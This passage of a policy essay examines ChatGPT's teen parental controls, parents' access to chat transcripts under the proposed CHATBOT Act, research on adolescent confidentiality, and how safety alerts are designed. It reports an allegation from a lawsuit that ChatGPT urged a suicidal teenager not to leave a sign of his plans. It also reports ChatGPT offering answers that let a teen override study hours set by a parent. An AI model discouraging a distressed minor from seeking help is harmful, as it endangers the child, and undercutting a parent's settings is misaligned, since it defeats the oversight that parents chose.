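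ChatGPT's controls probably reach fewer families than that survey suggests, because the teen has to agree too. The teens who agree may also be the ones who already get on with their parents. Teens who hide most of their lives from their parents are less likely to accept a parent's invitation, and their parents may have the most reason to worry.

Torney and Radesky asked in August how many parents and teens had linked accounts. When OpenAI released its first figures on teen use in October, press reports gave numbers for study tools and time spent but none for linked accounts. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that more than 180,000 teens had used study mode in one week, and nearly 1.2 million had used ChatGPT's interactive visuals for maths and science. If the earlier estimate of 100 million weekly users under 18 was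 about right, fewer than one in 500 of them used study mode that week. The comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different groups of minors, but even with a large error, the share of teens using study mode would be small.

### How well the controls work

FOSI tested the original controls in November 2025 with a simulated teen account. Its *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* reports weaknesses in age checks, delays before settings took effect, risky content and purchases inside chats. The testers called the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. The test came before teen mode, so it doesn't show how the current product performs.

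The October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media is much larger. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. They used the same prompts on similar accounts both times so that they could compare the teen mode with the version it replaced. Most of the accounts gave ages from 13 to 17, and some had a linked parent.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in the main tests, before and after the launch. Quiet hours shut down the app on schedule, but the testers found a way around them. They also got around study hours, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it.

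A teen may not need to get around study mode, because ChatGPT often offers to show the answer. The offer appeared in 43% of replies to a linked 13-year-old's account during study hours, and in 90% of replies to an unlinked 17-year-old's. OpenAI describes the offer as giving teens a say in how they learn. That is a reasonable aim for a 17-year-old who chose study mode herself, but when a mother has set study hours, the offer lets her son override her decision, and OpenAI doesn't tell her that he can.

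Other features had little visible effect. With study mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of the 80 runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in every run, up from about 80% of runs before the launch. Testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. They also found no difference between the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, so the teen mode does not visibly adjust for evolving capacities.

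Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, partly because of the missing alerts and poor crisis referrals. OpenAI disputes the testing. It said in a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the tests may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain missing alerts on newly linked accounts, but it doesn't explain the results for quiet hours or age prediction. The app had already shut down for quiet hours, as the parent's setting required, when the testers got around it, and age prediction works without a linked parent.

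The group has reasons to be biased both for and against OpenAI. It campaigns for stricter rules, but the OpenAI Foundation pays part of its institute's costs, as Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes. More importantly, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the group can't attribute every difference in the results to teen mode.

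OpenAI's figures are more favourable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that teens used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% of them talked to it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teen paused or stopped within five minutes. But many conversations end within any given five minutes, so this figure means little without a comparison group that got no reminder. A low average is also compatible with a large number of heavy users. If ChatGPT has tens of millions of teenage users, 2% of them could be several hundred thousand people or more.

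Neither set of evidence shows how often real teens defeat a parent's settings. The testers were adults looking for faults, and a 14-year-old who wants to keep chatting may not spend long looking for a way around the settings. A limit that a determined teen can get around may still get most teens to stop chatting at night. Parents are better off treating quiet hours as a rule they have told their teen about than assuming the software enforces it.

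### The teen's power to unlink

ChatGPT lets teens end parental supervision at any time by unlinking their account from a parent's. Common Sense Media objects that "parental control is not parental consent", because OpenAI requires minors to have a parent's permission but doesn't check for it at signup, and teens decide whether to link accounts in the first place. The group wants OpenAI either to require linking or to find a way to send alerts or help to teens who have no linked parent.

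The objection is strongest when the stakes are high. If the girl in Case 1 unlinks at twenty to eleven, her father loses control of her quiet hours and may not see the notice until breakfast, but she only loses some sleep. In Case 3, unlinking also stops the safety notifications. A girl who has begun to harm herself may unlink because she is about to write something she doesn't want her mother to know about. Her mother would learn that she had unlinked, but not why, and might take it for ordinary teenage impatience.

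The case for letting a teen unlink her account is that she has less reason to treat supervision as spying if she agreed to the link, can see what it controls and knows she can end it. J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, welcomed linked accounts but asked how to make such measures feel supportive to teens rather than alienating. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said at the launch that the controls work best alongside ongoing family conversations. Those conversations are easier with a teen who has agreed to the controls.

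Locking the link might also gain parents very little. Experts told Consumer Reports that teens can get around ChatGPT's controls without much trouble, and a father gets no notice when his daughter does this. If she unlinks openly, he finds out at once. His authority over her doesn't come from the link, so he can still ask her about it, insist that she link again, or take her phone.

The linked adult may also not be a real guardian. OpenAI sends its invitations to an email address or a phone number, so a girl's older boyfriend could persuade her to link her account to his. She would then need a way to unlink without his approval. OpenAI would still notify him that she had left, which could put her at risk, but if she couldn't unlink on her own, he would keep supervising her until somebody at OpenAI intervened.

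These arguments are persuasive for a 17-year-old, who will be free of parental controls within a year and needs practice at managing without them. They are weaker for a 13-year-old, who is more likely to unlink on impulse and less likely to set up a secret alternative, so a lock would work more often. Google's rule that a parent must approve suits her better, but it would be hard to defend for a 16- or 17-year-old and dangerous for a child whose parent is the threat.

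A delay would address most of the critics' worry about younger teens. When a 13- or 14-year-old unlinks an account, OpenAI could wait a day before the change takes effect and keep quiet hours and safety notifications on until then. A teen who unlinked in anger could change her mind, and a parent would have time to talk to her, but she could still leave without the parent's permission. Older teens could keep the present rule. A teen of any age who said she was afraid of the linked adult would need a faster way to unlink that didn't alert that adult.

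OpenAI could test this with its data on how many teens unlink, at what time of night, how many link again within a week, and how often teens unlink soon after a parent tightens a setting or receives an alert.

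## A child's privacy from parents

ChatGPT's parental controls let parents limit their child's companion without reading anything the child types. The original version of a bill before the US Senate would have let them read all of it. This difference matters most in Case 2, where the girl doesn't want her parents to learn of her questions about contraception or her attraction to girls, and nothing she writes suggests an emergency.

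### Privacy, confidentiality and secrecy

A child has privacy to the extent that other people can't find out what she thinks or does, as with a diary that nobody opens. Confidentiality applies once she has told somebody something, and means that the listener doesn't pass it on. Secrecy, in the sense that worries parents, means trying to stop someone from finding out, for instance by deleting messages or making up a story.

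A companion can keep a child's conversations private without helping her hide things from her parents. If the girl's mother asks, from her own linked account, what her daughter has been talking about, the companion can say that it doesn't pass on conversations and that she could ask her daughter. It should give the same answer even if the girl has discussed only chemistry, because refusing only when she had something to hide would reveal that she did. The companion would be helping her hide things if it advised her to clear her history before her mother came home, or wrote her a false account of where she was going on Saturday. Some requests fall in between. If she asks how to delete a conversation, the companion can explain the feature without recommending that she use it.

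The girl is also asking for a promise that the companion may not be able to make. "This stays between us" would be false if her parents could open the conversation, the developer's staff might review it, or she was typing on a tablet the whole family uses. The companion would do better to tell her what her parents can see on this account and that it won't volunteer the rest. ChatGPT can already do part of this, since teens can ask it which controls apply to them. If a companion doesn't know the settings, it should say so.

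The companion can keep a child's confidence and still encourage her to talk to her parents. It can ask whether there is someone at home she would like to tell, and help her work out what to say. Asking every evening would become pressure, and the companion should drop the suggestion if she has reason to fear how a parent would react.

### Four levels of access

A developer can give guardians no access to a minor's conversations, alerts only, summaries of topics, or full transcripts.

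| Level | What the guardian receives | What her parents learn in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the conversations | Nothing, unless she tells them |
| Alerts only | A message when the developer detects a serious concern | Nothing, provided neither subject counts as a concern |
| Topic summaries | A list or short account of subjects | Probably that she has asked about sex, and perhaps about sexual orientation |
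| Full transcripts | Every message | Both subjects, in her own words, with whatever else she has written |

With no access, the girl's parents are in the same position as if she had confided in a school friend. That suits Case 2 and would suit most 17-year-olds. But it leaves a 7-year-old alone with a product that no adult in the family can check, and it offers no help if a teenager is in serious danger.

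ChatGPT gives guardians alerts only. OpenAI may notify a linked parent about serious self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or when it deactivates an account over violent conversations. The message describes the type of concern but includes no transcript, and support staff can't supply one either. Neither contraception nor sexual orientation is on the list of alert topics, so the girl in Case 2 keeps her privacy. But if parents persuaded a developer to add "sexual activity" to the list, she would lose that privacy, even though the product still offered only alerts. A mistaken alert could also expose her indirectly. If she writes that she feels miserable about being different and a reviewer takes this for a risk of self-harm, her mother will ask what is wrong, and she will have to lie or explain.

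In Case 2, topic summaries like those Meta planned to offer for its AI characters may be a worse compromise than they seem, because they drop the context. "Contraception" could mean that the girl is having sex, is thinking about it, or has a biology test. Her tentative remark about girls could reach her father as "LGBTQ topics". Broader headings such as "health" and "relationships" would reveal much less. A developer could also leave sexual health and orientation out of every teenager's summaries, so that parents could infer nothing about their own child from an omission. It would then have to tell parents that the summaries are incomplete.

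Full transcripts are the most accurate way to show parents what a child and an AI companion discussed, and also the most intrusive. A mother who read one might be relieved to find sensible questions and answers, but she would also read her daughter's complaints about her and whatever the girl had written about her friends. Those friends never agreed to let the mother read about them, and one may have told the girl something that the friend's own parents don't know.

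In Case 2, the parents have more reason to know that the girl needs contraception than that she may be attracted to girls. If she needs contraception, a parent can take her to a doctor, pay for it and watch for side effects. Being attracted to girls isn't a health problem, and there is little her parents could do with the information that can't wait until she chooses to tell them. They may reply that they would have supported her. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, the Supreme Court sided, for now, with parents from whom schools had withheld information about a child's gender transition. But that case involved a change in how a child was living at school, while this girl has only written down a thought she isn't sure about.

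### What the CHATBOT Act would let parents read

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (S. 4407, 2026) would require chatbot companies to offer parents the highest of these levels. Republicans Ted Cruz and John Curtis introduced it on April 28 with Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. As introduced, the bill would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. A teen would need a parent's verifiable consent to open an account, and the parent could choose to make it a family account. The parent could then open a "full record" of the teen's conversations and activity, with tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what it contained.

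Analysis "at scale" matters as much as access to the "full record". A father who reads his daughter's diary has to sit down with it, and he may feel ashamed and stop. Software could search a year of her conversations for a boy's name, count how often she mentions sex, or flag every sentence about sexual orientation. It could show him the girl's one hesitant remark in Case 2 before anything else.

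The bill makes family accounts optional for teens, but it gives parents a reason to open one. If a parent consents without opening one, the company must lock settings such as time limits and notifications at their most protective level. A mother who only wanted her 17-year-old to get notifications would have to open a family account, which would also give her access to his conversations. She could also open the account a year after he started using the chatbot. The bill doesn't limit the record to what he writes from then on, so she could read a year of conversations that he had believed were private.

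Parents could also limit how long a chatbot may use a child's earlier messages to generate replies. That limit covers the chatbot's memory but not the parent's record, so a mother might still be able to read messages that the companion could no longer use to help her daughter.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5, after replacing its text with a substitute from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis. *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* quotes Cruz as saying that family accounts would ensure parents "can oversee their child's activity". The amended bill also requires companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, where a family account exists, to notify the parents. The Office of Senator John Curtis describes that duty more broadly, as applying whenever a minor asks about committing suicide. Neither description mentions transcripts.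 "Oversee" could mean reading every message or seeing a weekly total of minutes, so it is unclear from these descriptions what the girl's parents would learn in Case 2.

The committee sent the CHATBOT Act to the full Senate. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that another bill from the same meeting, the Kids Online Safety Act, stalled when Senator Rand Paul blocked a vote by unanimous consent, and that senators then left until November 9. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections. Cruz is therefore set to lose the committee's chair. If the CHATBOT Act lapses with this Congress, it may still be reintroduced, since two of its four sponsors are Democrats.

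### The case for and against parental transcripts

When the sponsors introduced the bill, Cruz said chatbots had left many parents "in the dark", and Schatz said they were isolating some children from family and friends, according to the Office of Senator John Curtis. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *CHATBOT Act*, cites reports that chatbots have encouraged self-harm, fostered emotional dependency and shown minors sexually explicit material. According to the summary, these dangers can grow in long conversations, which parents are least likely to see. The bill's supporters include the American Counseling Association, whose members know how much young people value confidentiality.

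EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), sent to the committee on the day of the vote, argues that companies would have to build the same monitoring system for users aged 8, 13 and 17, although families expect very different things at those ages. It also warns that a central record of teenagers' conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and people bringing lawsuits. In an earlier article, EFF asked what would happen if someone got into the record during a family dispute. A father fighting for custody, for example, might search it for complaints about the mother.

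EFF calls the record "permanent", but the bill doesn't say how long it must be kept. Many chatbots already store conversations, so part of the risk exists without any new law. However, a company that had to supply a full record might stop teenagers from deleting anything, which would remove a protection they have now.

Opponents of the bill also disagree about what should replace it. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* says Congress should encourage family accounts instead of requiring them. *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) reports that an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon argued that parents should manage children's habits with the tools they already have. The companies would then still decide what those tools can do.

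EFF's complaint about imposing one model on every family also applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI has decided that no parent may read a linked teen's transcripts, so a mother whose 13-year-old has already sent photographs to a stranger can't choose closer supervision. The bill would give her that choice, and it wouldn't require a father who trusts his 17-year-old to read anything. EFF says parents who want family accounts can choose a service that offers them, but the teenager often chooses the chatbot and may have used it for months before a parent hears about it.

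This is a good answer to the charge that the bill forces one style of parenting on everybody, but it doesn't justify leaving the teenager out of the decision. Under the bill, a 17-year-old has no say in whether a parent can read what she has written, and once she has a family account she has no more privacy than a 7-year-old.

The sponsors' evidence also justifies much less than giving parents full transcripts. Filters can block explicit material, time limits can prevent very long conversations, and alerts can flag self-harm. None of these requires a father to read what his daughter thinks about girls. Transcripts might reveal a danger that an alert misses, but few parents will read a year of conversations. Most would rely on the bill's analysis tools to find the worrying parts, and those tools could make the same mistakes as the software that sends alerts.

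### Whether teenagers confide when parents may find out

Transcripts help parents only if teenagers keep writing frankly when they know a parent can read what they write. The most relevant experiment concerns doctors. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 pupils from three Californian high schools to hear one of three versions of a recorded appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

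Among pupils promised either complete or limited confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to tell the doctor about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% of those promised neither. They were also more willing to come back for another appointment (67% compared with 53%). The share willing to return was 72% among pupils promised complete confidentiality and 62% among those promised limited confidentiality.

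These effects are worth having, but more than half the pupils would have kept sensitive matters to themselves even after a promise of confidentiality. ChatGPT can honestly offer only the limited promise, because OpenAI sends safety notifications. The trial suggests that mentioning exceptions puts some teenagers off but is still better than saying nothing. Since the pupils only reported what they would do, the trial can't show how many would have confided in a real doctor.

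Other research examines how parents find out about their children's lives. Psychologists used to measure how closely parents monitored a teenager by asking how much the parents knew. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that this measures what parents know, not how they learned it. They surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents about what the children volunteered, what the parents asked, and how much the parents controlled where the children went. Parents who knew a lot had mostly learned it because their children volunteered it. Children who told their parents more also broke fewer rules.

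That survey couldn't show whether confiding in parents improves behaviour, because children who behave well also have less to hide. *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective* (Kerr, Stattin and Burk, 2010) followed 938 pupils over two years. What the pupils disclosed predicted how much their parents later knew, but the parents' questions and rules did not. Neither study looked at parents who read a child's private messages. A father who reads his daughter's transcripts will certainly learn something, but the studies suggest he could also lose what she tells him herself, since she may stop confiding in him if she feels spied on.

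Studies of phone monitoring apps support the same conclusion, though their designs are weaker. *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) examined 75 Android apps for keeping teenagers safe online and found that 89% of the features served parental control. Very few helped teenagers manage their own behaviour or talk to their parents. *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 215 parents and their teens aged 13 to 17. Teenagers whose parents used such apps reported more harassment, unwanted sexual content and sexual approaches online. The apps may not have caused this, because parents are more likely to install one after something has gone wrong. But the survey provides no evidence that the apps kept teenagers safer.

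*Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), by the same group, analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had posted of 37 apps on Google's app store. Of these reviews, 76% gave one star, and the reviewers complained about lost privacy and damage to their relationship with their parents. Young people who don't mind an app seldom review it, so the percentage is weak evidence of how most of them feel. The complaints are still useful evidence of how monitoring can go wrong.

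Studies of generative AI are more recent and mostly small. Yu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI*, analysed 712 Reddit posts and 8,533 comments, and interviewed 13 parents and seven teenagers. The parents worried mainly about data collection, misinformation and unsuitable content. Many didn't know that teenagers used character chatbots for emotional support or virtual relationships. The teenagers worried about becoming addicted to those relationships. Because the chatbots had no parental controls at the time, some parents checked chat histories by hand or shared an account with their child.

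For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Chen and colleagues showed 24 parents 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. The parents wanted to see and adjust what happened in particular conversations, and they wanted controls that changed with the child's age. A single account-wide setting provides neither. The researchers didn't ask children what they would want their parents to see.

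The best evidence for transcripts is still the FOSI survey, in which most teen chatbot users accepted a parent checking their history. It suggests that many teenagers have little to hide or get on well with their parents, though the girl in Case 2 would probably also have accepted such checks a week earlier.

### From doctors and phones to companions

Ford's trial is partly relevant to companions, because a teenager deciding what to type, like one deciding what to tell a doctor, faces the risk that an adult at home may hear about it. But a doctor who learns that a girl is having sex can examine her and prescribe contraception, whereas a companion can only inform her and encourage her to see someone who can. If she confides in it instead of a doctor or an aunt, its confidentiality may leave her with less help. Protecting her privacy is therefore most useful when the companion also helps her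 reach someone in person.

She can also replace a companion far more easily than a doctor. If she learns that her mother reads her chats, she can open another chatbot without signing in. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would not require a parent's consent for a teen who doesn't create an account. Her mother would then see a year of chats about chemistry and conclude that all was well. So Ford's numbers may understate how much monitoring a companion would change what parents see, even if the girl keeps asking the same questions elsewhere.

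The phone studies probably understate how much privacy a child loses when a parent reads his conversations with a companion. A monitoring app typically shows a parent where a boy went, which websites he opened and whom he called. A companion's transcript may contain his half-formed thoughts, including some he has never said aloud and some he would disown the next day.

Stattin and Kerr's findings may carry over best because they concern the relationship between parent and child rather than a particular technology, but they come from Swedish teenagers before smartphones. A developer could get better evidence by repeating Ford's design, showing linked teenagers different accurate explanations of what their parents can see and asking which subjects they would still raise.

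### Telling a child about monitoring

In *General Comment No. 25*, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2021) applied the Convention on the Rights of the Child to digital technology. The committee accepts that parents may monitor their children, but holds that monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities. It warns that careless monitoring can stop a child from contacting a helpline or from looking up sensitive information, which the girl in Case 2 is doing. It also opposes digital surveillance of children that is routine, indiscriminate or without their knowledge.

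A general comment interprets the Convention for the governments that have joined it, and the United States hasn't. Even where the comment applies, "proportionate" is open to interpretation. Reading everything a child has written would often be proportionate for a 6-year-old, but it seems hard to justify as proportionate for a 15-year-old whose parents have no particular worry.

Britain has a more specific rule in *Age Appropriate Design* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2020), the data protection regulator's code for online services that children are likely to use. It is usually known as the Children's Code. If a service lets a parent monitor a child's activity or track the child's location, it must show the child an obvious sign whenever this is happening. It must also explain its parental controls in terms suited to the child's age. The code allows monitoring but warns that persistent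 monitoring can weaken a child's sense of private space, especially as the child gets older.

The CHATBOT Act as introduced would require companies to explain family accounts to parents, but its requirements for those accounts don't expressly include telling a teenager that a parent can read her conversations. A company could still follow the British rule in America and show her a sign, since nothing in the bill forbids it.

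Open monitoring lets a teenager ask her mother to explain the rule or argue that she has outgrown it, but it takes away a place to think aloud. For a child of 8 that loss is usually small, because she expects adults to be nearby and needs their help when something upsets her. For a girl of 15 with a question about sex it can be large, and she may turn to a less careful source when she sees the sign. A parent who gains access later should be able to read only what she writes after she has had a chance to see the sign.

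The main argument for covert monitoring is that it avoids this effect, because the girl doesn't know about it. A parent may learn of a danger that an openly monitored child would not have mentioned to the companion. But he can hardly use what he learns without revealing how he learned it. If the girl's father secretly reads that she may be attracted to girls, he can pretend not to know, hint at it, or confront her. When she works out what he has done, she has reason to distrust both him and the companion, and she may stop telling him things she would otherwise have shared freely.

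Covert parental access also becomes a problem when a teenager asks the companion, as one eventually will, whether her mother can read the conversation. The companion must then reveal the access, lie, or evade the question in a way that an alert 15-year-old will understand. Developers should therefore not build covert access. This won't stop a parent from reading the conversation on an unlocked phone, but it keeps the companion from deceiving the child it serves.

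An exception for serious danger would not clearly justify giving parents secret access to a boy's companion, even when a groomer has told him to delete everything if his parents become suspicious. The evidence is mostly in the boy's messages with the groomer, not in his conversations with the companion, so his parents have better reason to call the police.

### The right level of access for the girl in Case 2

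The girl is 15, so her parents should receive alerts about serious danger and nothing else about her conversations with the companion. The companion should explain contraception accurately, including how to get it and what it doesn't protect against. When she asks it to keep everything from her parents, it should tell her that they can't read the conversation, that the developer may notify them if it sees signs of serious danger, and that neither of the subjects she has raised is such a sign. It can then offer to help her tell one of her parents, and accept a refusal.

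Parents can justify more access when a child is younger. Parents of a 7-year-old can reasonably read full transcripts, with the child's knowledge, and COPPA entitles American parents to review personal information that an online service has collected from a child under 13. In the early teens, summaries under very broad headings could replace transcripts, and by about 15, alerts should normally be enough. These ages are a judgement, since no study has compared the four levels of access in an AI companion. A 13-year-old with a history of meeting strangers online may need closer supervision for a while, and her parents should tell her why and agree with her on when it will end.

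Some parents will still feel left out of an important part of their daughter's life, and they may be the people best able to help her. But if she tells them herself, she has chosen to trust them, and reading a transcript can't replace that. The companion can make that conversation easier to start.

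## When a companion should alert a parent

If the parents of a 15-year-old should receive alerts only about serious danger, somebody has to decide what counts. In Case 3, the girl mentions her own self-harm while talking about a friend, and adds that her mother must not find out. The companion could do real damage either by keeping her secret or by revealing it.

### Why serious harm can override her wish

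When a teenager tells her companion about self-harm, her wish for secrecy deserves some weight. She may have confided in it only because she thought it would tell no one else, and she is probably better off if she can talk about it somewhere.

But secrecy is more dangerous for her here than in Case 2. She loses control over one disclosure if her parents learn too early that she may be attracted to girls, but if nobody learns that she is in danger, she could suffer a permanent injury, or die and lose every later choice. She is also less likely to have a settled view about secrecy while she is in distress, since teenagers' judgement is weakest when their emotions are strong. Her mother can also do things the companion can't, such as look at an injury, sit with her or drive her to a clinic.

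This argument assumes that telling the girl's mother would help. It fails if her mother already knows and has found her a therapist, if the self-harm stopped a year ago, or if she is willing to tell her mother herself this evening. So the companion's developer should break her confidence only when serious harm is likely enough, the person it tells can reduce that harm, and no option that leaves her more control would get her help in time.

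Self-harm doesn't always mean that someone wants to die, but it makes suicide more likely later. The companion should therefore ask the child plainly whether she is thinking of ending her life, whether she needs medical care now and whether any adult knows.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but the software gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%.

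According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the family alleges that nobody who could have helped Adam heard about any of this, and that ChatGPT never directed him to human help. According to the complaint, Adam also wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. If so, ChatGPT discouraged the disclosure most likely to save him, which is worse than failing to send an alert.

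In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times and that he had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, and that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

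If OpenAI's count is right, the claim that ChatGPT never directed him to help is wrong. But the count doesn't answer the complaint that nobody told his parents, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times without alerting them. The misuse argument is weak when the user is a minor in crisis, because a developer can foresee that some distressed teenagers will ask for things its terms forbid.

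When Adam died, OpenAI had no system for alerting parents. It introduced one a month after his family sued. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that the company was flagging messages in which users threatened other people, but did not refer conversations about self-harm to law enforcement.

The Raines' case is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits over ChatGPT and mental health, including theirs, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August the court approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

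A newer suit concerns a death after OpenAI had introduced alerts. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents allege that at about 2:10 one morning in March, 23 days before his death, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that neither they nor the authorities received any warning. "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up," his mother said, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). LBCI does not report whether the family had linked their accounts, and OpenAI's system would have had no parent to notify if they hadn't.

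### How ChatGPT notifies parents

Safety notifications are on by default once a parent and teen link their accounts, but the parent can opt out. Software first looks for signs that the teen may be thinking about self-harm. Specially trained reviewers then read what it flags and decide whether the concern is serious. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that these reviewers are full-time employees and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the teen's message.

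The alert arrives by email, text message or push notification, and gives the type of concern but no transcript. OpenAI advises parents who receive one to ask about the teen's immediate safety, listen without judgement and help the teen contact someone they trust, a professional or a crisis line. Leaving out the transcript protects the teen's privacy, but parents then have to find out from the teen what happened, and they can't tell from the alert whether reviewers saw one worrying sentence or a month of them.

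OpenAI has since added two kinds of alert. One covers behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern. Trained reviewers again check the case before an alert is sent. This alert applies only to ordinary chats, not to ChatGPT Work or Codex. OpenAI words its standard more loosely than the one for self-harm, which requires a "serious" concern, so it may produce more false alarms about teenagers who are merely dieting.

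The other kind, introduced in July 2026, tells parents when OpenAI has closed a linked teen's account over violent activity. OpenAI says it does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger. The company may review these closures differently. The teen loses the account before the alert goes out, so a parent may have to deal with a frightening message and an angry teenager at the same time.

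Alerts stop when either person unlinks the accounts, and the parents of a teen who has never linked get none.

Common Sense Media tested the alerts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026). Its testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and reported that no alerts arrived. They spent up to an hour on these conversations, according to Engadget. OpenAI objected that the link between accounts takes several hours to become active, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The company also said that a technical fault may have delayed some messages.

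OpenAI's objection is partly fair, since the test can't show how often alerts fail on accounts that families linked months ago. But a father may well link accounts on the evening he becomes worried about his daughter, and he would then have no alerts for the first few hours. OpenAI could show him on the settings page when alerts will become active.

### What clinicians do

Therapists and doctors have long had to decide when to break a young patient's confidence. HIPAA, the US health privacy rule, lets a clinician disclose information without consent to someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent" threat, if she believes in good faith that the disclosure is necessary to do so. Britain's General Medical Council expects doctors to share information when a child needs protection from a risk of death or serious harm, whether or not the threat is imminent and even if the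 child objects. Under the American Psychological Association's code, psychologists may disclose information to protect a client from harm, and should explain the limits of confidentiality at the outset where they can.

A clinician who hears what the girl says in Case 3 can ask how often it happens, look at the injury, agree a plan for the night and watch how she reacts to the idea of telling her mother. The same person notices the danger, judges it and speaks to the parent. With ChatGPT, software detects the danger, an employee who can't ask the girl anything judges it from text, and her mother then has to act on a short message. The companion can ask the girl questions, which may determine how much information the employee has.

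OpenAI also monitors far more people than any clinic does. A teenager in a therapist's office is there because somebody already thinks she may need help, but most teenagers on ChatGPT are doing homework. This makes it much harder to limit false alarms.

### How many alerts would be right

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and OpenAI has published no equivalents. Suppose 1,000,000 teens have linked accounts and 2,000 of them are in acute danger. Software flags 90% of those in danger and 1% of the rest. Reviewers remove 90% of the false flags but dismiss 5% of the true ones.

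| Stage | Teens in acute danger | Other teens | Share of flags or alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linked teens | 2,000 | 998,000 | |
| After software detection | 1,800 | 9,980 | About 15% |
| After human review | 1,710 | 998 | About 63% |

About 85% of the software's flags are wrong, even though its error rates look low. Far more teens are safe than in danger, so the 1% of safe teens it flags outnumber the 90% of teens in danger it catches. Review raises the share of correct alerts to about 63%, but if each of the 11,780 flags took ten minutes to read, reviewers would need almost 2,000 hours. Even then, 290 of the teens in danger would go unnoticed, because the software would miss 200 and the reviewers would miss another 90.

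The alerts are less reliable when danger is rarer. If only 200 of the million teens were in acute danger, as might be true on a single day, fewer than 2% of the software's flags would be correct. After the same review, about 15% of the alerts would be correct.

The example also counts teens, whereas OpenAI's software scores individual messages, according to the Raine complaint. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one harmless message in 10,000, and its errors were independent, about 1% of teens who sent 100 harmless messages would get a false flag.

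Tracking patterns over time should help with both kinds of error. One dark joke means little, but Adam's flagged messages had increased roughly tenfold in four months, if the complaint is right. A system that tracked that increase would not have had to rely on the score of his last image.

### The cost of each mistake

A missed alert can lead to a child's death. When OpenAI launched its alerts, it said that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, but that "it's better to act" than to stay silent. In the example above, 1,710 correct alerts come with 998 false ones. These alerts do more good than harm overall unless a false alert does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That seems very unlikely if correct alerts prevent even a few deaths.

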